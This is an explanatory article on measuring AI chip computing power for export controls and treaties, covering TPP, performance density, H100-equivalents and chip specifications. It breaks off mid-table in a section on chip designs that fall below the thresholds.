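# Counting different AI chips in one unit: Total Processing Performance, performance density and H100-equivalents

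## Why different AI chips need a common unit

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the work of training and running AI models. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs). AMD sells competing GPUs, Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon and Huawei also have their own chips. Export-control officials, analysts who estimate how much computing power a country holds, and people drafting treaties on AI all have to add up stocks that mix several of these types, so they need a common unit. Two such units are in use. Total Processing Performance (TPP), from US export rules, multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The H100-equivalent expresses a chip as a multiple of NVIDIA's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

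The number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. According to *AI Chip Sales*, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips have about the capacity of 2.3 million H100s. One million H20s, a cut-down chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market, have the capacity of only about 150,000 H100s, and one million of NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, have that of about 8.8 million. A million Rubins therefore have almost 60 times the capacity of a million H20s.

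The same number of chips also provides more computing power over time, because newer chips are faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large systems from 2019 to 2025. In the leading systems, the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. The top system of early 2025, xAI's Colossus, had about seven times as many chips as the top system of 2019 and more than 50 times the computing performance. If speed per chip kept growing at that rate, the computing power allowed under a fixed cap on the number of chips would grow about tenfold in five years.

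### What an AI chip computes

A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers called weights, arranged in grids, or matrices. To run one layer of the network, the chip multiplies a matrix of inputs by a matrix of weights. Each number in the result comes from one row of the first matrix and one column of the second: the chip multiplies the first pair of entries, adds the product to a running total, and goes on to the next pair. One such step is a multiply-accumulate. It counts as two operations because it contains one multiplication and one addition. (Anyone who counts it as one will report half the speed for the same chip.)

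Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices produces 4,096 × 4,096 entries, each of which takes 4,096 multiply-accumulates (one multiplication and one addition). The total is about 69 billion multiply-accumulates, or 137 billion floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 has a peak rating of 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) for 16-bit numbers, so at full speed it would finish in about 0.14 milliseconds.

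Most of that speed comes from dedicated circuits that NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores. According to NVIDIA, they multiply and sum small matrices in a single instruction, while an ordinary circuit handles one element at a time. The chip analyst Lockwood lists the H100's ordinary circuits at 134 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, less than a seventh of the Tensor Core figure. A peak rating is the theoretical maximum of these circuits, and real programs run below it.

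Each chip has several peak ratings because it can work with numbers of different lengths. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 4-bit number only 16. Shorter numbers are less exact, but they take up less memory, and halving the length usually doubles how many a chip can multiply per second. Developers have moved steadily towards shorter numbers. Pilz and colleagues describe a shift in training from 32-bit to 16-bit and partly to 8-bit formats, and Epoch AI now considers 8-bit formats widely used both for running models and for training them at the major laboratories. NVIDIA's 4-bit format recovers some of the lost precision by giving each block of 16 values a shared scaling factor. NVIDIA says the loss of accuracy compared with 8 bits is often under about 1%.

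Many data sheets also complicate comparisons by listing sparse speeds, which assume that the chip can skip some multiplications because enough of the weights are zero. Dense speeds count all the multiplications. NVIDIA's H100 page lists a sparse 16-bit speed of 1,979 TFLOP/s, marked with an asterisk, and the dense speed is half that. Halving the sparse speed does not always work for newer chips, since Rubin's headline 4-bit speed is 50,000 TFLOP/s sparse and its dense speed is 35,000.

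### Memory and links between chips

Arithmetic speed helps only if the numbers reach the arithmetic circuits in time. Memory capacity sets how large a model a chip can hold, memory bandwidth sets how fast the chip can read it, and interconnect bandwidth sets how fast the chip can exchange data with other chips. Any of these can be the bottleneck, depending on the job.

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 GB, which just fits in the H100's 80 GB of memory. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read all the weights once for each token. An H100 reads 3,350 GB per second, so each pass takes about 21 milliseconds and a single conversation can get at most 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token, two operations per weight, would take less than a tenth of a millisecond at peak speed, so the arithmetic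 circuits are idle nearly all the time. An H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads 4,000 GB per second, so its maximum for the same job is higher, at 57 tokens per second.

When a chip reads a prompt, it can process all the tokens together, so it reads the weights once and uses them thousands of times. A prompt of 4,000 tokens needs about 560 trillion operations, which would take the H100 at least 0.3 seconds and the H20 at least 1.9 seconds. Training also processes large batches of text at once, so arithmetic speed matters most there too, as long as the links between chips are fast enough.

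Operators who serve many users can ease the memory bandwidth limit by generating text for several conversations together, so that each pass through the weights yields several tokens. But each conversation needs its own memory for the text so far, so memory capacity limits how many a chip can handle at once. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, but 1.4 times the memory bandwidth and nearly 1.8 times the capacity. NVIDIA reports that it runs Llama 2, a 70-billion-weight model, 1.9 times as fast. In that comparison the H200 handled 32 requests at once and the H100 only 8, so part of the gain probably came from the room for more requests. *NVIDIA B200*, a chip profile by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, also describes text generation as mostly limited by memory bandwidth.

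Interconnect matters when a job runs on many chips. In a large training run, each chip works on part of the data or part of the model, and the chips must repeatedly combine their results before continuing, so slow links leave them waiting. Links between racks are slower than links within a rack. A Rubin chip exchanges 3,000 GB per second with the other chips in its rack, but has only 450 GB per second of network bandwidth to machines outside it.

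### Specifications of the main chips

All speeds in the table below are dense. The H100, H200 and Rubin figures come from NVIDIA's product pages, including the one for the Vera Rubin rack, which is now in full production. The B200 figures come from the Blackwell data sheet (NVIDIA, 2026), and the MI325X figures come from AMD's data sheet. The B300 speeds are one eighth of those NVIDIA lists for a board of eight chips, and the B300's memory and power figures come from the cloud company Verda.

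Two rows are less reliable. The H20's figures come from a trade press article, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), which lists only one speed, 296 TFLOP/s. The article's density comparison with the H100 shows that this is the 8-bit speed. The 16-bit entry is half of that, on the assumption that the H20 has the same ratio between the two speeds as the H100. The TPUv7 entry is the H100's speed multiplied by Epoch AI's ratio of 2.3.

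| Chip | 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | 4-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect (GB/s) | Maximum power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3,350 | 900 | 700 |
| NVIDIA H200 SXM | 989 | 1,979 | none | 141 | 4,800 | 900 | 700 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 148 | 296 | none | 96 | 4,000 | 900 | 400 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 180 | 7,700 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
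| NVIDIA B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 270 | 7,700 | 1,800 | 1,100 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 2,615 | none | 256 | 6,000 | 896 | 1,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | – | about 4,550 | – | – | – | – | – |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 19,200 | 3,000 | – |

*"None" means that the chip has no 4-bit rating. The 8-bit speeds are for floating-point numbers. Interconnect figures add both directions.*

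NVIDIA gives no power figure for a single Rubin chip on that page, but it describes a 100-megawatt data center with 40,000 of them. That is 2,500 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the power used by everything else in the building. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

Rubin leads nearly every column, but the ranking of the other chips varies by column. The H20 is by far the slowest, yet it has more memory and faster memory than the H100, which is last in both memory columns. AMD's MI325X has 58% of the B200's speed but 42% more memory. The two Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300, are equally fast at 16 and 8 bits, but the B300 is 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits.

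Even a chip's "8-bit speed" can depend on whether the numbers are integers or floating-point. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) explains that NVIDIA gave up speed in other formats, including 8-bit integers, to make the B300 faster at 4-bit calculations. The B300 has about one twenty-fourth of the B200's speed on 8-bit integers, but the same speed on 8-bit floating-point numbers.

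Epoch AI argues that the choice of bit width makes little difference in most cases, because speed usually doubles when the width halves, as it does for the H100, the MI325X and the B200. But Rubin's speed more than quadruples between 16 and 8 bits, so one Rubin is worth 4 H100s at 16 bits and almost 9 at 8 bits. As chips like this enter the stock in volume, such exceptions may soon matter more than the usual pattern. Any conversion to a single number has to use one bit width or some mixture of them, and that choice determines how much each chip counts.

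### What a countable unit needs

A unit for a legal limit should be additive across chips, checkable by outsiders, and related to what the limit is for.

A measure is additive if the rating of a stock of chips is the sum of the ratings of the individual chips, however the owner divides them up. Speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth are additive, but speed per watt is not, since a thousand identical chips have the same speed per watt as one. However, a sum ignores how the chips are connected. Pilz and colleagues define a supercomputer's performance as the advertised dense speed summed over its chips. By that rule, a thousand chips in a thousand separate offices would score the same as a thousand chips wired together in one hall, which are far more useful for training a large model.

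Checkable means that two inspectors who know what chips are in a building will arrive at the same total. This is harder than it sounds:

- One name can cover several products. NVIDIA rates the Blackwell GPU at 9,000 TFLOP/s at 4 bits on its eight-chip boards and at 10,000 in its GB200 racks. The H100 also comes as a card, the H100 NVL, with 835 TFLOP/s at 16 bits in place of 989.
- Sources follow different conventions. SemiAnalysis lists the B200's interconnect at 900 GB/s and NVIDIA at 1,800, because one figure is for a single direction and the other for both.
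- Manufacturers revise their figures. NVIDIA's page for eight-chip boards still carries preliminary Rubin values of 22,000 GB/s for memory and 3,600 GB/s for interconnect, both well above those on the Vera Rubin page.
- Some chips lack a public data sheet. A would-be buyer posting as 12150073, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, wrote on NVIDIA's developer forum that there was no official one to be found for the H20. The reply was to contact the sales team.

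Measuring chips at work would avoid some of these problems, but the results would be harder to check. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Shanghai company, compares conversion rates projected from data sheets with the company's own calibrated rates. The two differed by 10.5% for the H200, 31.1% for Huawei's Ascend 910B and 74.2% for AMD's MI300X. The calibrated rates may well be closer to the performance a customer gets, but nobody can reproduce them from the data sheets, so an inspector would have to trust the company or repeat the tests.

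Li and colleagues also survey commercial units of computing. Planned computing futures use one H100 running at 16 bits for one hour. The Chinese firm DataCanvas bills customers in units of 312 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, sustained for an hour. Both units measure an amount of work done, which suits selling computing. A limit on a stock of chips instead needs a rate, which measures what the chips could do per second, whether or not anyone is using them.

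Which rate to count depends on what the limit is supposed to prevent. A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s in 8-bit speed but 1.2 million in memory bandwidth. A government worried about the training of ever larger models would have good reason to use the first figure. The second would be more useful if the government were worried about how many AI agents a rival could run at the same time.

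## Total Processing Performance: speed times bit width

US export rules make bit width part of the unit, so chips don't have to be compared at a single bit width. A chip's Total Processing Performance (TPP) is its peak dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in the numbers it multiplies. An H100 multiplies 16-bit numbers at 989.5 TFLOP/s, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. At 8 bits its dense speed doubles to 1,979 TFLOP/s, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832.

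The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and administers US export controls, introduced Total Processing Performance (TPP) in October 2023. The unit appears in ECCN 3A090, the entry in the US export-control list that defines controlled AI chips. The entry covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers some data-center chips with a TPP as low as 1,600, if their performance is high enough relative to their silicon area.

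### The formula

The technical notes to the entry, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), give this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

The exporter works this out for each processing unit on the chip and adds up the results. The terms have exact meanings:

- **MacTOPS** is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. BIS writes the operation as D = A × B + C, where A and B are the two numbers that the chip multiplies and C is the running total.
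- **The 2** follows the industry convention of counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations. Because of it, 2 × MacTOPS is normally just the speed on the data sheet.
- **Bit length** is the length of the longer of the two inputs, A and B. The length of the running total does not matter.

Google's first TPU is a useful example because its design was simple. A homework solution from Louisiana State University describes a grid of 256 × 256 units that multiplied 8-bit integers and added the products into 32-bit totals. At 700 million cycles per second, the 65,536 units performed 45.9 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so the chip's TPP is 2 × 45.9 × 8, or about 734. The 8 is the bit length of the inputs, and using the bit length of the totals instead would make the rating four times as high. This choice affects nearly every rating, because most AI chips keep running totals in a longer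 format than their inputs to stop rounding errors from building up.

Each multiply-accumulate takes in two new numbers to multiply. If both have the same bit length, TPP equals the number of bits that enter the multipliers each second, in trillions. The match with this physical quantity is a coincidence, since the 2 in the formula comes from a counting convention, but it helps explain why the ratings behave as they do.

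### Rating a chip

The speed in the formula is the theoretical maximum dense speed, so nobody has to run a test. BIS takes it to be the highest value that the manufacturer claims "in annual [presumably 'a manual'] or brochure". If the chip can work at several bit lengths, the exporter calculates a TPP for each and uses the highest.

The table below applies these rules to the data-sheet speeds of the main chips.

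| Chip | 16-bit speed × 16 | 8-bit speed × 8 | 4-bit speed × 4 | TPP | Ratio to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 2,368 | none | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| NVIDIA H100, H200 | 15,832 | 15,832 | none | 15,832 | 1 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,912 | 20,920 | none | 20,920 | 1.3 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Google TPUv7 | – | about 36,400 | – | about 36,400 | 2.3 |
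| NVIDIA B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 | 3.4 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 8.8 |

*"None" means that the chip has no 4-bit rating. The H20's 16-bit entry and the TPUv7 entry rest on estimated speeds.*

The choice of number format makes no real difference to the ratings of the H100, the MI325X and the B200, but it does for the B300. NVIDIA made the B300 three times as fast in 4-bit floating point as in 8-bit, so its rating is 54,000 at 4 bits and 36,000 in the longer floating-point formats. The exporter must use the highest value, 54,000. Without that rule, the exporter could choose 8-bit integers, on which the B300 is so slow that its rating would be about 1,500, lower than the H20's.

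TPP is easy to check because it relies on the manufacturer's claims, but it also inherits the inconsistencies of data sheets. NVIDIA lists two 4-bit speeds for the Blackwell GPU, which give it a TPP of 36,000 on eight-chip boards and 40,000 in GB200 racks. If both products contain the same integrated circuit, "the highest value the manufacturer claims" would seem to mean 40,000 for both. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024), a set of corrections to the 2023 rule, requires exporters who notify the agency of a shipment instead of applying for a license to state the TPP and attach a data sheet or similar document.

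The sum over processing units also covers chips made of several pieces of silicon, or dies. AMD joined two identical dies in its MI200 accelerators, and NVIDIA's B200 has two large dies in one package, each contributing 18,000 to the chip's TPP. The 2023 notes do not mention packages, but their definition of chip area refers to "logic dies" in the plural, so BIS evidently had such chips in mind. Whether dies are counted together matters because the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) set a new TPP threshold of 21,000. Applications to export chips to China can qualify for case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, if the chips are below both this threshold and a separate limit on memory bandwidth. The B200 is far above the TPP threshold, though each of its dies would be below it if counted separately.

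The 2023 notes can be read as including a GPU's ordinary circuits, as well as its matrix circuits, in "all processing units", but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not seem to apply them that way. At 134 TFLOP/s, the H100's ordinary circuits would add 2,144 to its rating and bring it to 17,976. In the 2026 rule, BIS gives AMD's MI325X as an example of a chip below 21,000. The MI325X's matrix circuits alone come to 20,920, and its ordinary circuits are much faster than the 5 TFLOP/s at 16 bits needed to reach 21,000, so counting them would put the chip above that line.

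People outside government have adopted the formula too. The website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligent AI, has a draft treaty that defines an H100 as 990 TFLOP/s at 16 bits "or" a TPP of 15,840. These figures also leave out the ordinary circuits. The two measures agree for the H100 but not for every chip. One Rubin equals about 4 H100s by 16-bit speed and almost 9 by TPP. The draft uses the sum of TPP for its limit on clusters, so the ambiguity doesn't affect that limit.

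### From "bits × TOPS" to TPP

US officials had to decide how to count operations on short numbers long before there were AI chips to control. Until 2006 they rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance, which included these operations. By then even cheap processors could do them in bulk, mainly for video and sound. In *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that counting them overstated a machine's capability for scientific work by up to a factor of two. The agency switched to Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only operations on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more.

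That measure suited scientific supercomputers, but it misses nearly all of what an AI chip does. The H100 reaches only 67 TFLOP/s at 64 bits, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. So when BIS wrote its first controls on AI chips in October 2022, it needed a measure that again counted operations on shorter numbers, without giving them too much weight.

BIS chose "bits × TOPS", the bit length times the trillions of operations per second, and set the threshold at 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers is exactly at the threshold. NVIDIA's A100, the leading AI chip of the time, is just above it, since 312 TFLOP/s times 16 bits is 4,992. BIS did not weight every threshold by bit length. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide to the new entries, lists a separate entry for less powerful chips that started at 8 TOPS, with no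 multiplier.

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, several of them about this measure. One commenter pointed out that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition. A chip that performs 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers scores 2,400 if each multiply-accumulate counts as one operation and 4,800 if it counts as two, so the definition could determine whether the chip reached the 4,800 threshold.

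Another commenter asked about the phrase "bit-manipulation operations, and/or bitwise operations" in the old technical notes, which could be taken to cover any data processing, even by a chip in a network router. BIS replied that it had not meant to control telecommunications equipment. A further comment concerned programmable chips, which have no obvious peak speed because they cannot calculate anything until a user configures them. The commenter suggested a practical manual. BIS discussed the idea with its technical advisory committee but decided to simplify the text instead.

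In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the five old technical notes with four new ones and renamed the measure TPP. Under the new notes, only multiply-accumulates count, each as two operations. The threshold stayed at 4,800, which a chip can reach with 600 trillion integer operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion floating-point operations per second at 16 bits. TPP is therefore much the same quantity as "bits × TOPS", but defined so that different people calculate the same value. The rule made larger changes elsewhere. According to the press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), the bureau dropped a test of interconnect bandwidth and added one of performance per unit of chip area.

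Programmable chips remained hard to rate. The 2023 entry explicitly covers them, along with GPUs, TPUs and several other types, but the notes give no special method for them. An exporter has to use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, even though a customer's configuration may be much slower.

The April 2024 corrections include no change to the TPP formula, and the January 2026 rule still uses TPP. As of August 2026, applicants for AI hardware licenses still had to add up the TPP of every chip in each item, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a customs reference site.

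### Is bit width the right weight?

The simplest alternative would be to count operations and ignore their bit width. Chips with circuits for short numbers would then look much more powerful than they are for other work. The table below compares this count with TPP and with a steeper weighting by the square of the bit width. Each column shows the chip's best result among its 16-, 8- and 4-bit formats, divided by the H100's best result.

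| Chip | Speed alone | Speed × bits (TPP) | Speed × bits squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AMD MI325X | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 17.7 | 8.8 | 4.4 |

By speed alone, a B200 counts as 4.5 H100s, although it is only 2.3 times as fast at both 16 and 8 bits. The rest of the difference comes from the B200's 4-bit mode, which the H100 lacks. If a limit were based on speed alone, NVIDIA could easily halve the chip's rating by removing the 4-bit mode, and the chip would still be as good as before for all 8-bit and 16-bit work. Removing that mode would not change the chip's TPP.

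Regulators could also rate every chip at one bit width, but manufacturers could then slow their chips down at that width only. Rubin's lead over the H100 is already less than half as large at 16 bits as at 8, even though NVIDIA presumably did not design the chip with such a rule in mind.

#### The cost of the circuits

TPP gives operations on short numbers too much weight if the weight is meant to reflect how much circuitry an operation needs. To multiply two integers, a standard circuit multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other and adds up the results. Two 16-bit integers need 256 of these one-bit products, two 8-bit integers need 64 and two 4-bit integers need 16. Halving the length therefore cuts the number of products by a factor of four, but it only halves the TPP weight.

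The fall can be even steeper for floating-point numbers. Each has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a significand that holds its digits. To multiply two of them, the chip only has to add the exponents, but it must multiply the significands. The significand is 11 bits long in the standard 16-bit format, 4 bits in a common 8-bit format and 2 bits in the usual 4-bit format, so the multiplication takes 121, 16 and 4 one-bit products respectively.

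Halving the bit width usually doubles a chip's speed, though it should make the chip at least four times as fast if only the multipliers mattered. The gain is probably smaller because the multipliers are only part of the chip. The wiring that delivers numbers to them grows with the number of bits, not its square, and the adders that keep the running totals hardly shrink because the totals stay long. If a designer keeps the same data paths and sends half-length numbers through them, twice as many numbers arrive per second, but the number of bits stays the same. TPP, read as the number of bits entering the multipliers, therefore stays the same too.

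Chip designs usually follow this pattern, but manufacturers can depart from it. NVIDIA did so with the B300, whose extra 4-bit speed raises its TPP. Weighting speed by the square of the bit width would rate the B300 the same as the B200.

Weighting speed by the square of bit width has a worse defect, because it also favors numbers longer than AI work needs. The H100's 67 TFLOP/s at 64 bits, which is used for scientific calculations, would score 67 × 64², or about 274,000, while its 989.5 TFLOP/s at 16 bits would score about 253,000. Under TPP, its 64-bit speed scores only 4,288.

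#### The value of the results

A limit on AI chips is meant to restrict what people can do with them, so how useful an operation is should matter more than the resources it takes. Suppose one chip performs 1,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, another performs 2,000 trillion at 8 bits, and neither supports any other format. Both have a TPP of 16,000. If a model trains just as well with 8-bit numbers, the second chip is twice as useful because it finishes in half the time. But it may be useless for a job that needs 16 bits.

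Recent practice points towards the first case, since the major laboratories already use 8-bit formats widely. NVIDIA reported in 2025 that it had trained a 12-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens in its 4-bit format, with results close to those of 8-bit training, though it kept some layers in a longer format. It also reports little loss of accuracy when finished models run at 4 bits. These results help NVIDIA sell its chips, and a 12-billion-weight model is small. Still, if the results hold more widely, a 4-bit operation is worth nearly as much as an 8-bit one for much of the work, although TPP counts it as only half as much.

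A cap set in TPP therefore becomes looser as developers move to numbers with fewer bits. A training run of 10^25 operations would take 10,000 H100s about 12 days at their peak 16-bit speed and about 6 days at their peak 8-bit speed, but the chips' TPP is the same in both cases. On B200s, a developer who went from 16 bits to 4 could perform four times as many operations per second, again with no change in TPP and without buying or declaring any new chips.

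For training runs, the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website requires developers to count either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 operations at 8 bits therefore counts as 10^24, while a conversion in proportion to bit width would give half that. When rating a chip, however, the draft gives an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one. The two rules are less inconsistent than they look, because a chip that can run at both widths gets the same TPP either way, and a limit on training runs has to stop developers from lowering their count by changing format.

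The best argument for the linear weight is that inspectors do not need to agree on what a 4-bit operation is worth or find out which formats the chips' owner uses. Speed usually doubles when the width halves, so most chips get the same rating in every format. Any other weight would require an estimate of each format's value, which would need revision whenever training methods improved.

### Hard cases

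**Shared scale factors.** In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, each block of 16 values shares an 8-bit scale factor, so a value takes up 4.5 bits on average. The 2023 technical notes predate the Blackwell chips that introduced this format and do not mention scale factors. On the most natural reading, the inputs to the multiplication are the 4-bit values themselves, which gives the B300 a TPP of 54,000. Counting the bits in storage would give 60,750. Treating the scale factor as an 8-bit input would give 108,000, but that seems far-fetched because the chip applies scale factors once per block, not once per value.

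To save memory, developers often store a model's weights at 4 bits and keep the numbers they multiply by those weights at 16 bits. This does not affect an H100's rating, because software expands the weights to 16 bits before the chip multiplies them. If a chip could multiply 4-bit by 16-bit numbers directly, the bit length of the operation would be 16, the longer of the two. But a 4-by-16 multiplication needs 64 one-bit products, as many as an 8-by-8 one, which counts as 8. TPP would therefore overrate such a chip relative to the circuitry it needs. Counting the shorter input would be worse, because a manufacturer could then cut a chip's rating to a quarter by shortening only one of the inputs.

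The notes exclude sparse speeds, which count skipped multiplications by zero, for chips that handle both sparse and dense matrices. Including them would double the H100's TPP to 31,664 and raise Rubin's from 140,000 to 200,000. The exclusion is reasonable for current GPUs, which gain speed from sparsity only if developers set weights to zero in a fixed pattern. It is harder to apply to some experimental chips that multiply by working through one of the two numbers bit by bit and skipping the zeros. Such a chip might need one step for an 8-bit number with one nonzero bit and eight steps for a number with eight. Its "theoretical peak" therefore depends on the data, and the notes do not specify which data to assume.

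TPP overrates older chips for models that run well at 8 bits. NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, has Tensor Cores that accept only 16-bit inputs, so it gains no speed from 8-bit numbers. It runs at 125 TFLOP/s, which gives it a TPP of 2,000. The H20 handles 8-bit numbers at 296 TFLOP/s and has a TPP of 2,368. For an 8-bit model, the H20 therefore has almost 2.4 times the V100's speed, although its TPP is only 1.2 times as high. Analysts who compare all chips at 8 bits, as Epoch AI does, avoid this error.

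A processor for scientific work that performed 75 trillion operations per second at 64 bits, and was no faster at shorter bit lengths, would have a TPP of 4,800. A chip that performed 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits would have the same TPP and come under the same entry, but it would train a model four times as fast.

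## Performance density: processing per unit of chip area

A TPP threshold applies to each chip individually, so a buyer can compensate for it by using more chips that each fall below it. Suppose NVIDIA split the H100 into four chips, each with a quarter of its circuits. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold that BIS set in 2022, and the four together could do as much arithmetic as one H100.

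The Bureau of Industry and Security added a second measure in October 2023 to close this gap. The agency argued that without it, buyers could match the combined power of restricted chips by ordering a larger number of smaller data-center chips. The agency had also learned that some chips not covered by the 2022 rule were nearly as good for training AI models as the ones it covered.

Performance density is a chip's TPP (its speed times its bit width) divided by the area of its advanced logic silicon in square millimeters. The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 on 814 mm², which gives it a density of 19.4. Splitting the chip into quarters would divide both its TPP and its area by four, so each quarter would also have a density of 19.4.

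### Which silicon counts

The rule calls the area in this formula the "applicable die area". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines it to include all logic dies made with a process that uses non-planar transistors. In an older, planar transistor, current flows through a flat channel at the surface of the silicon, and the gate that switches it on and off lies on top. In a non-planar transistor, the channel stands up like a fin, and the gate wraps around three sides of it, or all four in the newest designs. The gate then controls the current better, so the transistor can be smaller. Most large manufacturers switched to non-planar transistors at the 16- and 14-nanometer generations, about a decade ago, and all the leading AI chips now use them.

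The area excludes memory dies and logic dies made on older, planar production lines. BIS presumably left these out because a manufacturer could otherwise lower a chip's performance density by adding a large, cheap, nearly empty die to the package.

The definition still leaves some awkward cases. It treats all non-planar processes alike, so a square millimeter of 16-nanometer logic counts as much as one of 3-nanometer logic, which holds several times as many transistors. Read literally, the definition might also include the small logic die under each stack of high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers have begun to make with non-planar transistors in the latest generation. The dies under six stacks could then add more than 600 mm² to a chip's area, although they do none of its matrix multiplications. A chip made entirely with planar transistors has an applicable die area of zero, so its performance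 density is undefined and only the plain TPP threshold can apply to it.

### The thresholds

ECCN 3A090 combines density with TPP. These are the figures that BIS adopted in October 2023:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a, first test | 4,800 or more | any |
| a, second test | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b, first test | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
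| b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A data-center chip falls under the entry if it meets any one of these tests. Under the 2023 rule, exporters needed a license to send data-center chips in paragraph a to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally refuse it. Paragraph b covers weaker chips that a developer with enough resources could still use to train large AI systems. For these, the exporter could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to hear whether it needed a license. In its April 2024 corrections, BIS specified that the notification must give the chip's performance density as well as its TPP.

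Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, regardless of their performance density. A gaming chip with a TPP of 4,000 can therefore be exempt even if the same chip would fall under paragraph a when marketed for data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on how to define this distinction more precisely. It required only a notification for the few gaming chips with a TPP above 4,800.

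The figure of 5.92 is the density of a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 811 mm², almost the size of the H100. A smaller chip therefore fails the density test if the same design, enlarged to about that size, would reach a TPP of 4,800.

BIS has amended the entry several times since 2023. Paragraph c now covers high-bandwidth memory sold separately from processors if its memory bandwidth density exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimeter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November 2026 rule, lists no changes to the TPP or performance density thresholds.

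The table below applies the 2023 thresholds to three generations of NVIDIA's data-center chips and to imaginary fractions of an H100.

| Chip | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | neither |
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | a |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | a |
| A quarter of an H100 | 3,958 | 204 | 19.4 | a |
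| A tenth of an H100 | 1,583 | 81 | 19.4 | neither |

The A100 is barely above the TPP threshold and only 2% above the density threshold. The quarter of an H100, which the 2022 threshold would not have covered, now falls under paragraph a because of its density. The tenth of an H100 is still not covered because BIS set no density limit for chips with a TPP below 1,600.

### Staying outside the rule

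A manufacturer can sell a data-center chip without a license or a notification by making it large and slow. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 must have a density below 3.2, so it needs at least 2,400 / 3.2 = 750 mm² of logic. That is close to the 858 mm² that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. NVIDIA's H20, with a TPP of 2,368 on a die the size of the H100's, has a density of 2.9 and is outside both paragraphs.

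At a TPP of 2,400, the density limit drops to 1.6 and the minimum area rises from 750 to 1,500 mm², so the chip needs at least two dies. At a TPP just under 4,800, the minimum area is 3,000 mm².

The other option is to make chips so small that the density test does not apply. The table below compares these options for a manufacturer with the H100's technology, which can fit up to 19.4 TPP on each square millimeter.

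| Type of chip | TPP per chip | Logic area per chip (mm²) | Chips to match one H100 | Total logic area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 1 | 814 |
| Several large dies | just under 4,800 | 3,000 | 3.3 | 9,900 |
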